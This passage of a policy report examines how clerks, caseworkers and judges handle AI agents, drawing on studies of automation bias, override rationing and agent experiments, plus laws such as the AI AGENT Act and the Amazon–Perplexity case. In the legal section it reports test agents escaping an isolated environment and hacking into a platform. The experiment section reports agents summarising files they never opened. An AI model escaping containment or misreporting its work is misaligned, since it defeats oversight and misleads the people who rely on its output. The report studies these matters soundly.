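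### How far judges resemble clerks

Unlike a clerk, a judge may lawfully set rules for her own courtroom. Her published orders are formal rules, though local ones, and litigants can read them before filing. A clerk's answer exists only in how she treats each form, so a resident may not learn of it until the form comes back. Clerks also share a manager who could impose one answer on all of them, whereas federal judges are largely independent of one another.

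The orders therefore cannot show how much clerks differ, but they suggest that clerks would not agree on their own. Judges disagreed about what counts as AI, who must disclose it and whether it matters, even though they have more legal training, more time to write and more shared procedural rules than clerks do.

The judges who wrote orders may also have been those with the strongest views, in which case the profession disagrees less than the orders suggest. Few of these judges refused AI outright. They disagree mainly over the conditions for accepting it, a smaller difference than that between a clerk who processes an agent's form and a clerk who sends it back. Written orders also give little information about enforcement, since two judges with identical wording may react quite differently when a filer forgets the certificate.

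### When differences between officials are useful

Some variation reflects differences in local conditions. An office that has just uncovered a wave of false claims has reason to ask more questions about agent-filed forms than one that serves mainly housebound people who need the help. Denning writes that McGee is developing a model order on generative AI that courts can adapt to their own needs. Local conditions can justify differences between places, but they do little to justify differences between two clerks at neighbouring desks who receive the same mix of residents.

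Differences between officials can also help researchers measure the effects of a decision. The disability study mainly set out to learn whether benefits discourage work, and it relied on similar applicants getting different answers depending on which examiner they happened to get. Simply comparing people who got benefits with people who did not would have been misleading, because the second group is healthier. Among applicants whose outcome depended on the examiner, receiving benefits reduced employment two years later by 28 percentage points.

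That knowledge depended on some applicants drawing strict examiners and faring worse, and nobody had asked for their consent. An office that wants to compare two ways of handling AI agents can do it more fairly by choosing both deliberately, making sure that each is lawful and tolerable, and stopping when it has an answer. It also has to record what happens. Judge Stephen Vaden told Bloomberg Law, in *Judges Reflect on GenAI Use One Year After ChatGPT's Debut*, that no lawyer had yet reported using AI under his disclosure order. That could mean lawyers were not using AI or were not admitting it, and the order gave him little evidence of which.

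Judges have ways to compare their approaches. McGee has revised his order once and invites comments on it, and a consortium of judges who share what they know about AI has 325 members, according to MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. Clerks in different counties seldom have anything similar, so they can disagree for years without learning from their differences.

Critics of the judges' orders reply that such experiments burden the people who have to follow them. *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* (2023) argues that a patchwork of orders causes confusion, raises costs and may deter people from tools that would help them use the courts, while existing rules already forbid the misuse that worried the judges. The objection is stronger for people who deal with many officials, such as a lawyer with cases before ten judges or a developer whose agent files forms in 50 counties,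 than for a resident who deals with only one office.

Even variation that nobody learns from may be worth tolerating, because the remedies can be worse. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar who responded to *Refugee Roulette*, concluded that people sometimes have to live with unequal justice and warned against drastic remedies, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues did not want quotas for judges either, and recommended better training and stronger appeals. A quota would make two judges' totals match, but they could still disagree about every applicant.

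## Studies of officials who work with AI systems

The main objection to the idea that frontline officials make policy on AI agents is that software may leave them nothing to decide. An agency may hope that software will make two clerks treat the same form the same way, but if the software decides the case, the clerks may no longer have a decision to make.

### The argument that discretion has moved to designers

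Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that in some large agencies software had moved discretion from frontline staff to the people who design the systems. One of their two Dutch cases was the office that awarded student grants, where officials once had wide freedom. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

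Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the software gradually took over more of the assessment. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's answer. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, staff typed in the forms and the computer produced the decision. A person reviewed an application only if the student objected.

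The other case was speeding. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if, for example, a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system that replaced this, a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computers send out a fixed fine, which is no longer reduced for a missing sign.

Designers and legal staff still had to decide what the software would do. They defined vague terms and turned statutes into decision trees, and Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the new street-level bureaucrats. The student-grant system, for instance, contained a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court rejected. Such a reading is a more complete de facto policy than anything a clerk could create, because the computer applies it to every case.

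Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) extended the argument to AI in *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*. They expect AI to speed up the shift of discretion away from frontline staff, and they call judgement that passes from officials to machines "artificial discretion". If they are right, a benefits clerk's opinion of AI agents will soon matter very little, because whoever builds the online portal will decide whether an agent can log in, and the clerk will never see the applications the portal blocks.

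The objection is convincing for some offices, but Bovens and Zouridis limited it to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases under detailed legal rules. They left open whether it would apply to teaching, nursing or policing. The objection is strongest where the law has an if/then structure, as a speed limit does. It is weaker for new kinds of cases, because designers can only write rules for questions someone has thought to ask. Even the automated grant office kept a few officials to handle objections to its decisions. Applications filed by AI agents are likely to start out as exceptions that officials handle, and when designers eventually write a rule for them, they may well copy what those officials have been doing.

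Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, review research on earlier government software and find that its effect on frontline discretion depended largely on the task. Some systems reduced discretion, while others gave officials better information for exercising it. In one Dutch study they describe, software recorded social workers' decisions about subsidies but not how much discretion each decision involved, so managers with such records could easily believe that discretion had disappeared.

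### Do officials defer to AI advice?

Officials can also lose their discretion in practice while keeping the final say. If a caseworker accepts whatever the software recommends, the software's designers are making the decisions. Psychologists call this excessive deference "automation bias."

In three experiments published together in 2023, researchers in the Netherlands tested whether people follow a prediction more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert. Participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

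| Participants | Did they defer more to the algorithm than to the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 904 members of the public | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, members of the public were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made them more careful, so it is uncertain how far the public's behavior reflects that of officials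 in ordinary circumstances. Comparing responses to algorithms and experts also cannot rule out that people trust both too much, and equally so.

*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers who respond this way can catch a bad recommendation, but they will also disregard a good one that contradicts their prejudices.

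For *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Snow interviewed 13 people in children's services in the United States and Britain about how they used three tools that flagged or scored children at risk. Nine said they combined the tool's advice with their own judgement and would sometimes change a decision because of it. Ignoring the tool was the next most common pattern, and deferring to it was rare. One practitioner treated the tool's advice like that of an experienced colleague. Another said the tool guarded against the high tolerance for neglect that people build up after years in social work.

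Seven of the nine also showed signs of bias when Snow gave them invented cases. In one, a tool rated a boy as low risk apart from some concern about his school attendance. Snow told the practitioners that staff had closed an almost identical case the week before, and that the child had turned out to be suffering abuse. Several said this would make them more cautious about the boy. Snow classes this as a bias towards memorable events, partly because these practitioners described themselves as worried or overly sensitive. But a recent failure in a nearly identical case is also evidence about the tool, and she accepts that she cannot rule out that they were responding rationally.

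Her sample is small, and five of the 13 were not yet using the tool they discussed, so their answers were hypothetical. People may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they defer to the computer. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on Dutch agencies that found the opposite problem, with officials relying too heavily on expert systems. These systems improved the legal quality of decisions when they covered the whole case, but most errors occurred when a system covered only part of it and officials over-relied on it for the rest. A benefits tool designed before AI agents existed would leave such a gap if it checked the income figures on a form but not who had filled it in.

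These studies suggest that wholesale deference is less common than the objection requires, at least for tools that only give advice. They also show why an agency should not treat the rate at which officials accept a tool's recommendations as a measure of its influence. Suppose a caseworker accepts 80 of a tool's 100 recommendations, but only because she had already reached the same conclusions. The records will show that she followed the tool 80 per cent of the time, although it changed none of her decisions. Two caseworkers who use the same tool in this way will differ in their decisions as much as they did before.

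### Overrides as a limited budget

Officials may also accept a recommendation they disagree with so they can save their objections for a more important case. A supervisor who tolerates a few overrides a month may question an official who makes ten, and a good programme has a limited number of places. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this by giving an official a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of cases.

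In each round of the model, two households need the same place. The standing rule gives it to the one that is worse off. Half the time, the other household would benefit more, and the official can use an override to give the place to that household. She can see how much an override would gain in the current case, but does not know how much one would gain in later cases.

Her best strategy is to override only when the gain meets a threshold, which is the gain she can expect from having one more override later. Suppose she has two cases and one override, half of all cases offer a gain, and those gains average 10. An override saved for the second case has a half chance of being useful and would then bring 10 on average, so saving it is worth 5. She should therefore override in the first case only for a gain of 5 or more.

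The threshold depends on how many cases and overrides remain. Suppose every available gain is 10. If she has one override and three cases to come instead of two, saving the override on the first case leaves two later chances to use it, so the threshold rises to 7.5. If she has two overrides for the three cases, the threshold falls to 2.5, because she will need both of them later only a quarter of the time.

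How often she overrides depends on how the gains are spread out. The table below again assumes two cases and one override. The average gain is 10 in both rows, so the threshold is 5 in both.

| Gains available in half of cases | Chance she overrides in the first case | Chance she overrides in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 50% | 25% |
| Usually 2, but 82 one time in ten | 5% | 47.5% |

An official has no reason to wait when all gains are alike, but when a few are very large, she saves the override in case one turns up. Multiplying every gain by 100 would also multiply the threshold by 100 and leave these percentages unchanged. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions, with any number of cases and overrides. An office where mistakes do more harm will therefore not necessarily see more overrides.

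In the second row, the official lets the rule stand in 45 per cent of first cases even though she knows a better answer. A manager who counted overrides would mistake this for agreement. A pattern of accepted recommendations can become an office's de facto policy even though the staff who apply it think it is often wrong.

The model assumes that the official judges each gain accurately, wants the greatest total benefit and faces a hard limit. Real limits are usually softer, and an official who fears blame has another reason not to override the recommendation. The model is most useful for showing what override counts can miss.

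### Placements for homeless households in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelters or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no scoring tool and relied on professional judgement, so the researchers reconstructed the usual practice by training a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override whenever it differed from the tree's prediction.

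How often caseworkers departed from the usual placement varied with the supply of places. When exits from transitional housing in the previous week were one standard deviation (about four exits) higher than usual, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19 per cent lower. When exits from shelters were one standard deviation (about six exits) higher than usual, those odds were 16 per cent higher. This fits the model, in which a free place makes an override easier, but it would also fit almost any theory in which officials respond to scarcity. The researchers treat it only as a consistency check.

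The odds of an override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most later months. In the model, an official would use overrides early like this if most gains were of similar size.

The researchers nevertheless call the timing pattern descriptive, because staffing and intake schedules could also produce it. A busy Monday alone would not raise the share of placements that depart from usual practice, but households that had waited through the weekend might arrive in worse condition, so Monday's cases could include more in which a caseworker's judgement differed from the tree's prediction. The researchers cannot distinguish this explanation from deliberate rationing with their data.

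"Overrides" is also an imprecise word for these departures, because no rule or machine had recommended anything, and some of the departures may have followed an unwritten rule that the tree did not detect. The records show how caseworkers used discretion under scarcity before they worked with algorithms, but not how the same people would have treated an AI system's advice.

### What changes when the system acts

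The research on deference covers an older generation of tools, which gave officials a score, a flag or a recommendation and left the decision to them. Its results are still the best evidence on how officials weigh a machine's advice, but they are now mainly of historical interest because an AI agent may act before any official has considered what it should do.

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before a person notices. If a tool recommends closing a benefits case, a caseworker who disagrees can leave the case open. If an agent has already closed it, sent the letter and cancelled the next payment, she has to find out what happened and reverse each step. Overriding the agent then takes more work than accepting its decision, whereas with older tools that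 only made recommendations, the two could take about the same effort.

Agents also make many small choices that never reach an official as recommendations. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of an agent compiling evidence, which must decide what to include and how to present it. The police officers in the Dutch experiment could compare the system's advice with their own view of the case, but a caseworker who knows a file only through an agent's summary has less basis for forming an independent view.

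Agents based on language models complicate the argument that discretion has moved to designers. The Dutch grant system contained an explicit reading of the travel rules, which a court could examine and reject, but nobody writes out such a reading for each choice a language model makes. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Read and Ignore* that earlier automation moved decisions into the system's design, while these agents exercise discretion themselves. How much they exercise depends partly on the employee who writes the instruction. A caseworker who tells an agent to "see where we stand" on a file delegates far more discretion than one who asks it to list the missing documents.

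Such delegation may be happening with little guidance. Kozachek and Srivastava cite a survey of British public-service professionals in which 45 per cent said people in their area of work used generative AI, and 32 per cent said there was clear guidance on its use.

### Interviews with German officials about oversight

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials to find out whether existing arrangements could provide the oversight an office needs when it uses an AI agent. Three worked for federal agencies, two for state agencies and one for a municipality.

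In these agencies, separate units handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and each could veto a project. Project teams consulted them at specific events, such as starting a project, using a new type of data or moving from a trial to wider use. Oversight generally stopped once a unit gave its approval. Only one of the six officials mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority.

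The relationship was often adversarial. Some officials said their teams scaled projects down before the compliance units saw them. Staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, so they tended to see supervising an imperfect tool as another burden. Projects went better when specialists from different units worked together from the start.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that this arrangement will not work for agents, because an agent produces too many events for a department to refer each one to a separate unit. They argue that much of the oversight must move to the departments that use the agent, with some central control remaining. The officials whose work the agent was meant to lighten would then supervise it, and would need training and a redefined job.

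The reasoning is persuasive, but the interviews only describe how agencies oversee ordinary digital projects, and the researchers inferred the conclusions about agents. All six officials had taken a course on AI that one of the researchers coordinated, so they probably knew and cared more about the subject than their colleagues did. EU law separately requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but that requirement does not give busy caseworkers more time to do it.

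### What agents did with vague instructions

Kozachek and Srivastava tested what a supervising official might have to deal with. They built four sets of files modelled on ordinary public work: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a programme for monitoring waterways. Each set contained problems that the relevant team had the authority to fix, such as overdue reviews, gaps in the data and unequal provision that showed up only when files were compared. The correct answers could be checked against the records.

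Ten language models worked in these folders under four instructions. Three were open-ended: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". The fourth asked for a short summary of the files. Each model ran 15 times with each instruction in each folder, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps. The folders changed only when the agent wrote to them, so no outside event could have prompted its actions.

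Agents given an open-ended instruction read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. When asked for a summary, they produced something in 86 per cent of runs but read the records in only half, so many of the summaries described files the agent had not opened.

The researchers also sorted the open-ended runs by what the agent had written by the end.

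| Result of the run | Share of open-ended runs |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing and ran until the limit | 80.3% |
| Read at least five files, then stopped without writing | 2.7% |
| Wrote only generic or trivial text | 6.3% |
| Wrote something that matched the records | 9.3% |
| Wrote something that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

No manager would tell an agent to do what it wants, so the researchers added 600 runs with a more realistic instruction: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The new instruction made little difference for the nine models also used in the main test. They mentioned at least one of the planted problems in 59 per cent of runs but worked on any of them in only 3.1 per cent.

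These figures probably make the agents look more passive than they would be in an office. The agents could not ask anyone questions, and in about a third of the open-ended runs they stated they needed an instruction. The researchers had to count that as inaction, although a cautious official might prefer a request for instructions to a guess. In a real office, the agents would also receive emails and deadlines to react to.

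Another limitation is that most of the models were small or dated from 2025 or earlier. The tenth model in the additional runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced an older version that was no longer available, and it behaved very differently. It worked on a planted problem in 87 per cent of its runs, and in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. One model is weak evidence of a trend, but if stronger agents are generally more active, officials will spend less time wondering why nothing happened and more time looking for errors in finished work.

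Either way, some of the work returns to the employee who delegated it. Someone has to notice that an agent did nothing, or write the detailed instruction it lacked. When an agent puts a wrong budget figure in a report, someone has to check the report against the records. If nobody does, the error reaches the residents, patients or students whom the records concern.

### Choosing an agent and answering for it

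Some of this burden depends on which model is chosen before frontline staff see the agent. The researchers' own university needed an assistant to advise on admissions, and its legal and data-protection requirements narrowed the choice mainly to European models. Among the European models tested, Apertus-8B produced something in 90 per cent of open-ended runs and Mistral Small in 3.3 per cent. The university chose Mistral Small. More than half of Apertus's open-ended runs had yielded only generic text, while none of Mistral Small's output was generic or contradicted the records.

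Another university could reasonably have wanted a more active assistant and accepted more checking. The choice determined in advance how often staff would have to correct an agent and how often they would have to prompt it, so the people who buy a system hold discretion, as do its designers and users. Buyers have little to guide them. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents and found no test that met all their criteria for public-sector use, which included realistic public-sector tasks and measures of cost and fairness.

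With so many people involved, each can blame another when an agent makes a mistake. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears in this way. They argue that ethics sinks result from design choices about the system and the organisation, and are not an inevitable effect of AI. Their conditions for using AI in government include a clear line of human accountability and a way for the people who work with a system to verify that it works correctly.

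The second condition is harder to meet when officials are busy. Suppose an agent prepares 60 benefit renewals overnight and a caseworker has the morning to approve them. If checking one against the original documents takes ten minutes, checking all of them would take ten hours. Her signature on all 60 would identify her as the responsible official, but she could not have verified them all. If her office expects them by noon, it has in effect decided that nobody will check most of the agent's work.

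## What current laws, standards and guidance leave to the official

A caseworker may have 60 renewals to approve by noon, and a clerk may be holding a form that a resident's own AI agent filled in. Both need to know who may admit an agent, what proof of authority it must show, and what to do when they are unsure. Several governments have published rules or guidance that bear on these questions, but they wrote them mainly for companies that build agents, organisations that deploy them and the largest online platforms. These documents offer very little help to a clerk who has to deal with an outsider's agent.

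### The AI AGENT Act and the "custodial user agent"

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, comes closest to answering all three questions. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026. He introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July, and it went to the Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

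In Warner's June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a "custodial user agent" is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The arrangement must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The user chooses the agent, and the platform must let it manage the user's purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user".

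The agent's provider must first register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC may let providers vouch for themselves when they register, and then has 180 days to evaluate them. People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so a hobbyist would have to register before sending a home-made agent to shop on one of these platforms.

A platform could turn away an agent if its provider had not registered, it repeatedly facilitated fraud, or its user had withdrawn consent. The platform could also set security standards, which it would have to file with the FTC for publication. If it refused an agent under those standards, it would have to give the provider its reasons and send the FTC a report, which would be made public without the sensitive details. The provider would then have 14 days (a provisional figure in the draft) to fix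 the problem, and could appeal. The FTC could admit the agent if it found the refusal arbitrary or unsupported.

These reports would make refusing access riskier for platform employees than it was for the clerk in the blame example, because employees would have to justify each refusal on security grounds in a document that competitors and journalists could read. But the draft covers only consumer services with more than 50 million US customers, in fields such as retail, social media and personal finance. A very large bank might qualify, but a county benefits office would not.

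The draft also leaves the form of proof to two federal agencies. The FTC would have 180 days after enactment to write rules that make an agent's request "verifiable". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have the same time to find or develop standards for credentials that state what a user has delegated. Until those rules and standards exist, a bank officer would have no specific form of proof to check.

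Even a perfect credential would not settle every case. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not resolve when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user did not authorise. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. A compliance officer reviewing that payment would see a genuine customer, a registered agent and an unusual amount, but would still have to guess whether the customer would dispute it.

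Compulsory access also carries a security risk. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Warner cited the incident to support his proposals. Davis Wright Tremaine agrees that it shows the value of security conditions and records, but also asks to what extent the bill would give attackers more ways into a platform.

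### Rules for organisations that use AI themselves

NIST has started work on agents without waiting for Congress. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It invited comments on agent security until 9 March and on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation until 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury says the identity project aims to work out how businesses can authenticate agents and control their permissions, and that a demonstration may follow.

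The initiative is not binding, but Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what buyers require. Banks could therefore come to treat a voluntary NIST standard as compulsory, much as employers came to treat grievance procedures.

A working credential would let the clerk check which resident had authorised an agent and for what. Such credentials are easier to build for a business, which knows its own staff and decides which agents to connect to its systems. A county would have to decide whose credentials to trust before relying on one from a resident's agent, and a resident with an unusual or home-made agent might have none.

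The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the people who operate such a system, ensure a human can intervene, and offer affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. A federal caseworker could cite these requirements if her agency's agent wrongly closed a case. The memorandum contains no procedure for handling an agent that belongs to a member of the public, and it does not apply to county offices.

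The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for over-reliance, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

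As passed in 2024, the Act set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as benefits. If that date holds, employers will owe caseworkers that training and authority under the Act 16 months later than originally planned. The duties would help a counter clerk less, because a resident's agent that fills in a form is not assessing eligibility for the public authority.

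On 22 January 2026, Singapore announced a framework to guide organisations in deploying agents responsibly, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists four steps that organisations should take. They should assess risks and limit what agents can do, keep people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and train and inform its users. Each organisation has to work out which points in its own procedures are critical. If its managers don't, the employee who supervises the agent will have to decide when to step in.

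| Text and status | Who may admit an agent | Proof of authority | When an official is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act, a pending bill | The user chooses, and a large platform must admit the agent unless it has a permitted reason to refuse | A verifiable request, in a form the FTC would define | The platform may refuse on security grounds, but must give reasons and report it |
| NIST's initiative, voluntary | No rule | Under study | No rule |
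| M-25-21, for federal agencies | The agency, for its own systems | No rule for outside agents | A trained person must be able to intervene in high-impact uses |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The organisation, for its own systems | No rule for outside agents | The overseer may disregard the output or stop the system |
| Singapore's framework, guidance only | The organisation, for its own systems | No binding rule | Accountable people step in at points the organisation chooses |

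### Whose access is it when an agent logs in?

An agent often has to log in to a user's account before any official sees its work. American courts are still deciding whether the agent needs the website's permission as well as the user's. The main case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop for users.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's assistant kept shopping on its site despite technical blocks and a demand to stop. The outcome depends on who "accessed" Amazon. If the user did, she has a valid account, and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity does not matter. If Perplexity did, it needs its own permission, which Amazon can withdraw.

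Amazon's side treats the agent's provider as a separate party. On this view, as Wu (2026) explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the provider is like a friend whom a customer sends to the shop. She may trust him with her wallet, but the shop can still turn him away. The leading precedent concerned Power Ventures, a rival social network that collected Facebook users' data with their consent. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that once Facebook had objected, Power needed Facebook's permission too, because the data was on Facebook's servers.

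Judge Maxine Chesney followed that precedent on 9 March 2026 and barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon users' accounts while the case continued. She found that the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

There are also practical arguments for this view. A site owner has to deal with the damage if an agent malfunctions, and the user may be unable to pay for it. Amazon later told the appeals court that site owners need to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software trade association supported Amazon, arguing that treating the user as the one who accesses the site makes it unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing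 in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

Perplexity argues that the agent is part of the user's equipment. It compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, likewise argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

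Wu supports this view with a 2021 Supreme Court case about a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate. The sergeant had broken his department's policy but not the anti-hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy limited only his reasons for using it. Wu argues that a website's ban on certain software is similar because it restricts how a customer enters her account, not whether she may enter. On this argument, breaking the ban should not expose her or her software's maker to a criminal charge.

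On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled Chesney's order. The judges wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The assistant ran in the browser on the user's computer, and Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, so it was the user who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further challenge, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

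The suit continues. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this law, and sent the case back. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead.

The Ninth Circuit's view is the more convincing reading of a criminal statute, but Wu shows that it rests on a detail that may soon be out of date. Many agents run on their provider's computers, not the user's. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. The judges left open whether a provider with more control over its agent could count as having entered the site. Two residents could give identical instructions to two agents and only one of them break the law, because of where the software runs, which neither they nor a clerk would normally know.

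Wu would instead base the decision on whom the agent is acting for. If a user asks for the cheapest washing powder and the agent looks it up, the user's permission should cover the visit. If the agent also copies the shop's whole price list for a database that its provider sells, it is acting for the provider, which needs the shop's consent. This test is better in principle because it concerns what the agent does, but it is harder to apply because the site never receives the user's instruction. Wu replies that the site's operator can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through a lawsuit, but an official working through a queue can do neither.

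Websites can also keep agents out by contract. The Ninth Circuit stated in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and showed users a notice that an unauthorised agent breached its conditions. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the dispute. It objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages and, as Wu points out, it runs its own agent that buys from other retailers' sites.

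Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns in a comment on McCarthy's post that such contracts could get people into legal trouble for everyday activities if they don't check the terms of every site they visit. United Airlines' terms, for example, ban unauthorised booking agents.

None of these rulings requires a benefits office to accept a form. They concern access to a computer, and the judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The rulings also don't settle whether a clerk should treat an agent as a tool or a representative. The Ninth Circuit treats Perplexity's assistant as a tool, while Warner's draft would make a registered agent the user's "authorized representative". These positions are legally compatible because they belong to different laws, but a clerk could cite either one to justify what she was already inclined to do.

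### Who has to fill the gaps

Clerks have to decide for themselves what to do with an agent that comes from outside a public office, because the bill requires only large platforms to admit such agents, and M-25-21, the EU's oversight duties and Singapore's framework concern an organisation's own systems. Clerks must settle whether the resident really authorised the agent, whether that authority covers signing, and how long they may hold the form while they ask. Other official advice, such as the Western Australian Ombudsman's guidelines on complaints written with AI, covers only part of this. If an office improvises in the same way for years, its practice may even create a legitimate expectation under English law.

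Compliance officers have to judge individual payments. A credential could one day prove that a customer authorised an agent to shop, but not that the customer wanted eleven purchases from unfamiliar merchants in four minutes. Warner's draft regulates a platform's outright refusal to deal with an agent, and has no procedure for the more common case in which an officer trusts the agent but doubts a payment. The officer can release, hold or report the payment. None of the five texts would protect her from blame if she released it in good faith and it proved fraudulent.

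Nobody has the job of deciding in advance who pays when an AI agent with valid authority makes a mistake. Consumers, sellers, platforms and providers each have reason to blame one another, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that existing rules on unauthorised transactions fit autonomous software poorly. Courts will presumably decide who bears some of these losses, case by case.

No one has to keep a public count of how offices treat agents. Warner's draft would require an agent to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to its user on request, but it would not give the office that receives the agent's work a right to see them. A paper on audit trails has circulated among US secretaries of state, but a vendor wrote it and it has no official standing. The draft would also require platforms to report the agents they refuse on security grounds, but a county could spend a year returning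 every agent-filed form as "incomplete" without having to report it to anyone.

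## Tested ways to guide discretion

A county that no longer wants each clerk to guess what to do with an AI agent's form can write a rule, or it can leave the decision to the clerks and try to improve how they make it. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of these two approaches. A rule, such as "accept an agent's form if the resident has signed it", settles the question before anyone acts. A standard, such as "accept an agent's form if it is reliable", leaves most of the question open until a case arrives. Rules usually cost more to prepare, but standards cost more to use because residents and clerks have to work out what they mean each time.

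A rule that costs $500,000 to prepare and saves $20 of staff time per decision would pay for itself after 25,000 decisions. A county that receives 200 agent-filed forms a month would take more than ten years to reach that number, while a state that receives 10,000 a month would take two and a half months. Whether the rule is worth preparing also depends on its other effects.

| Assumption | Saving per decision | Decisions needed to recover the cost |
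|---|---|---|
| The rule saves only staff time | $20 | 25,000 |
| Residents also save $5 each because they know the answer in advance | $25 | 20,000 |
| The rule gets one more case in 20 wrong than clerks would, at $200 a mistake | $10 | 50,000 |
| Only 40 per cent of forms fit the rule | $8 | 62,500 |

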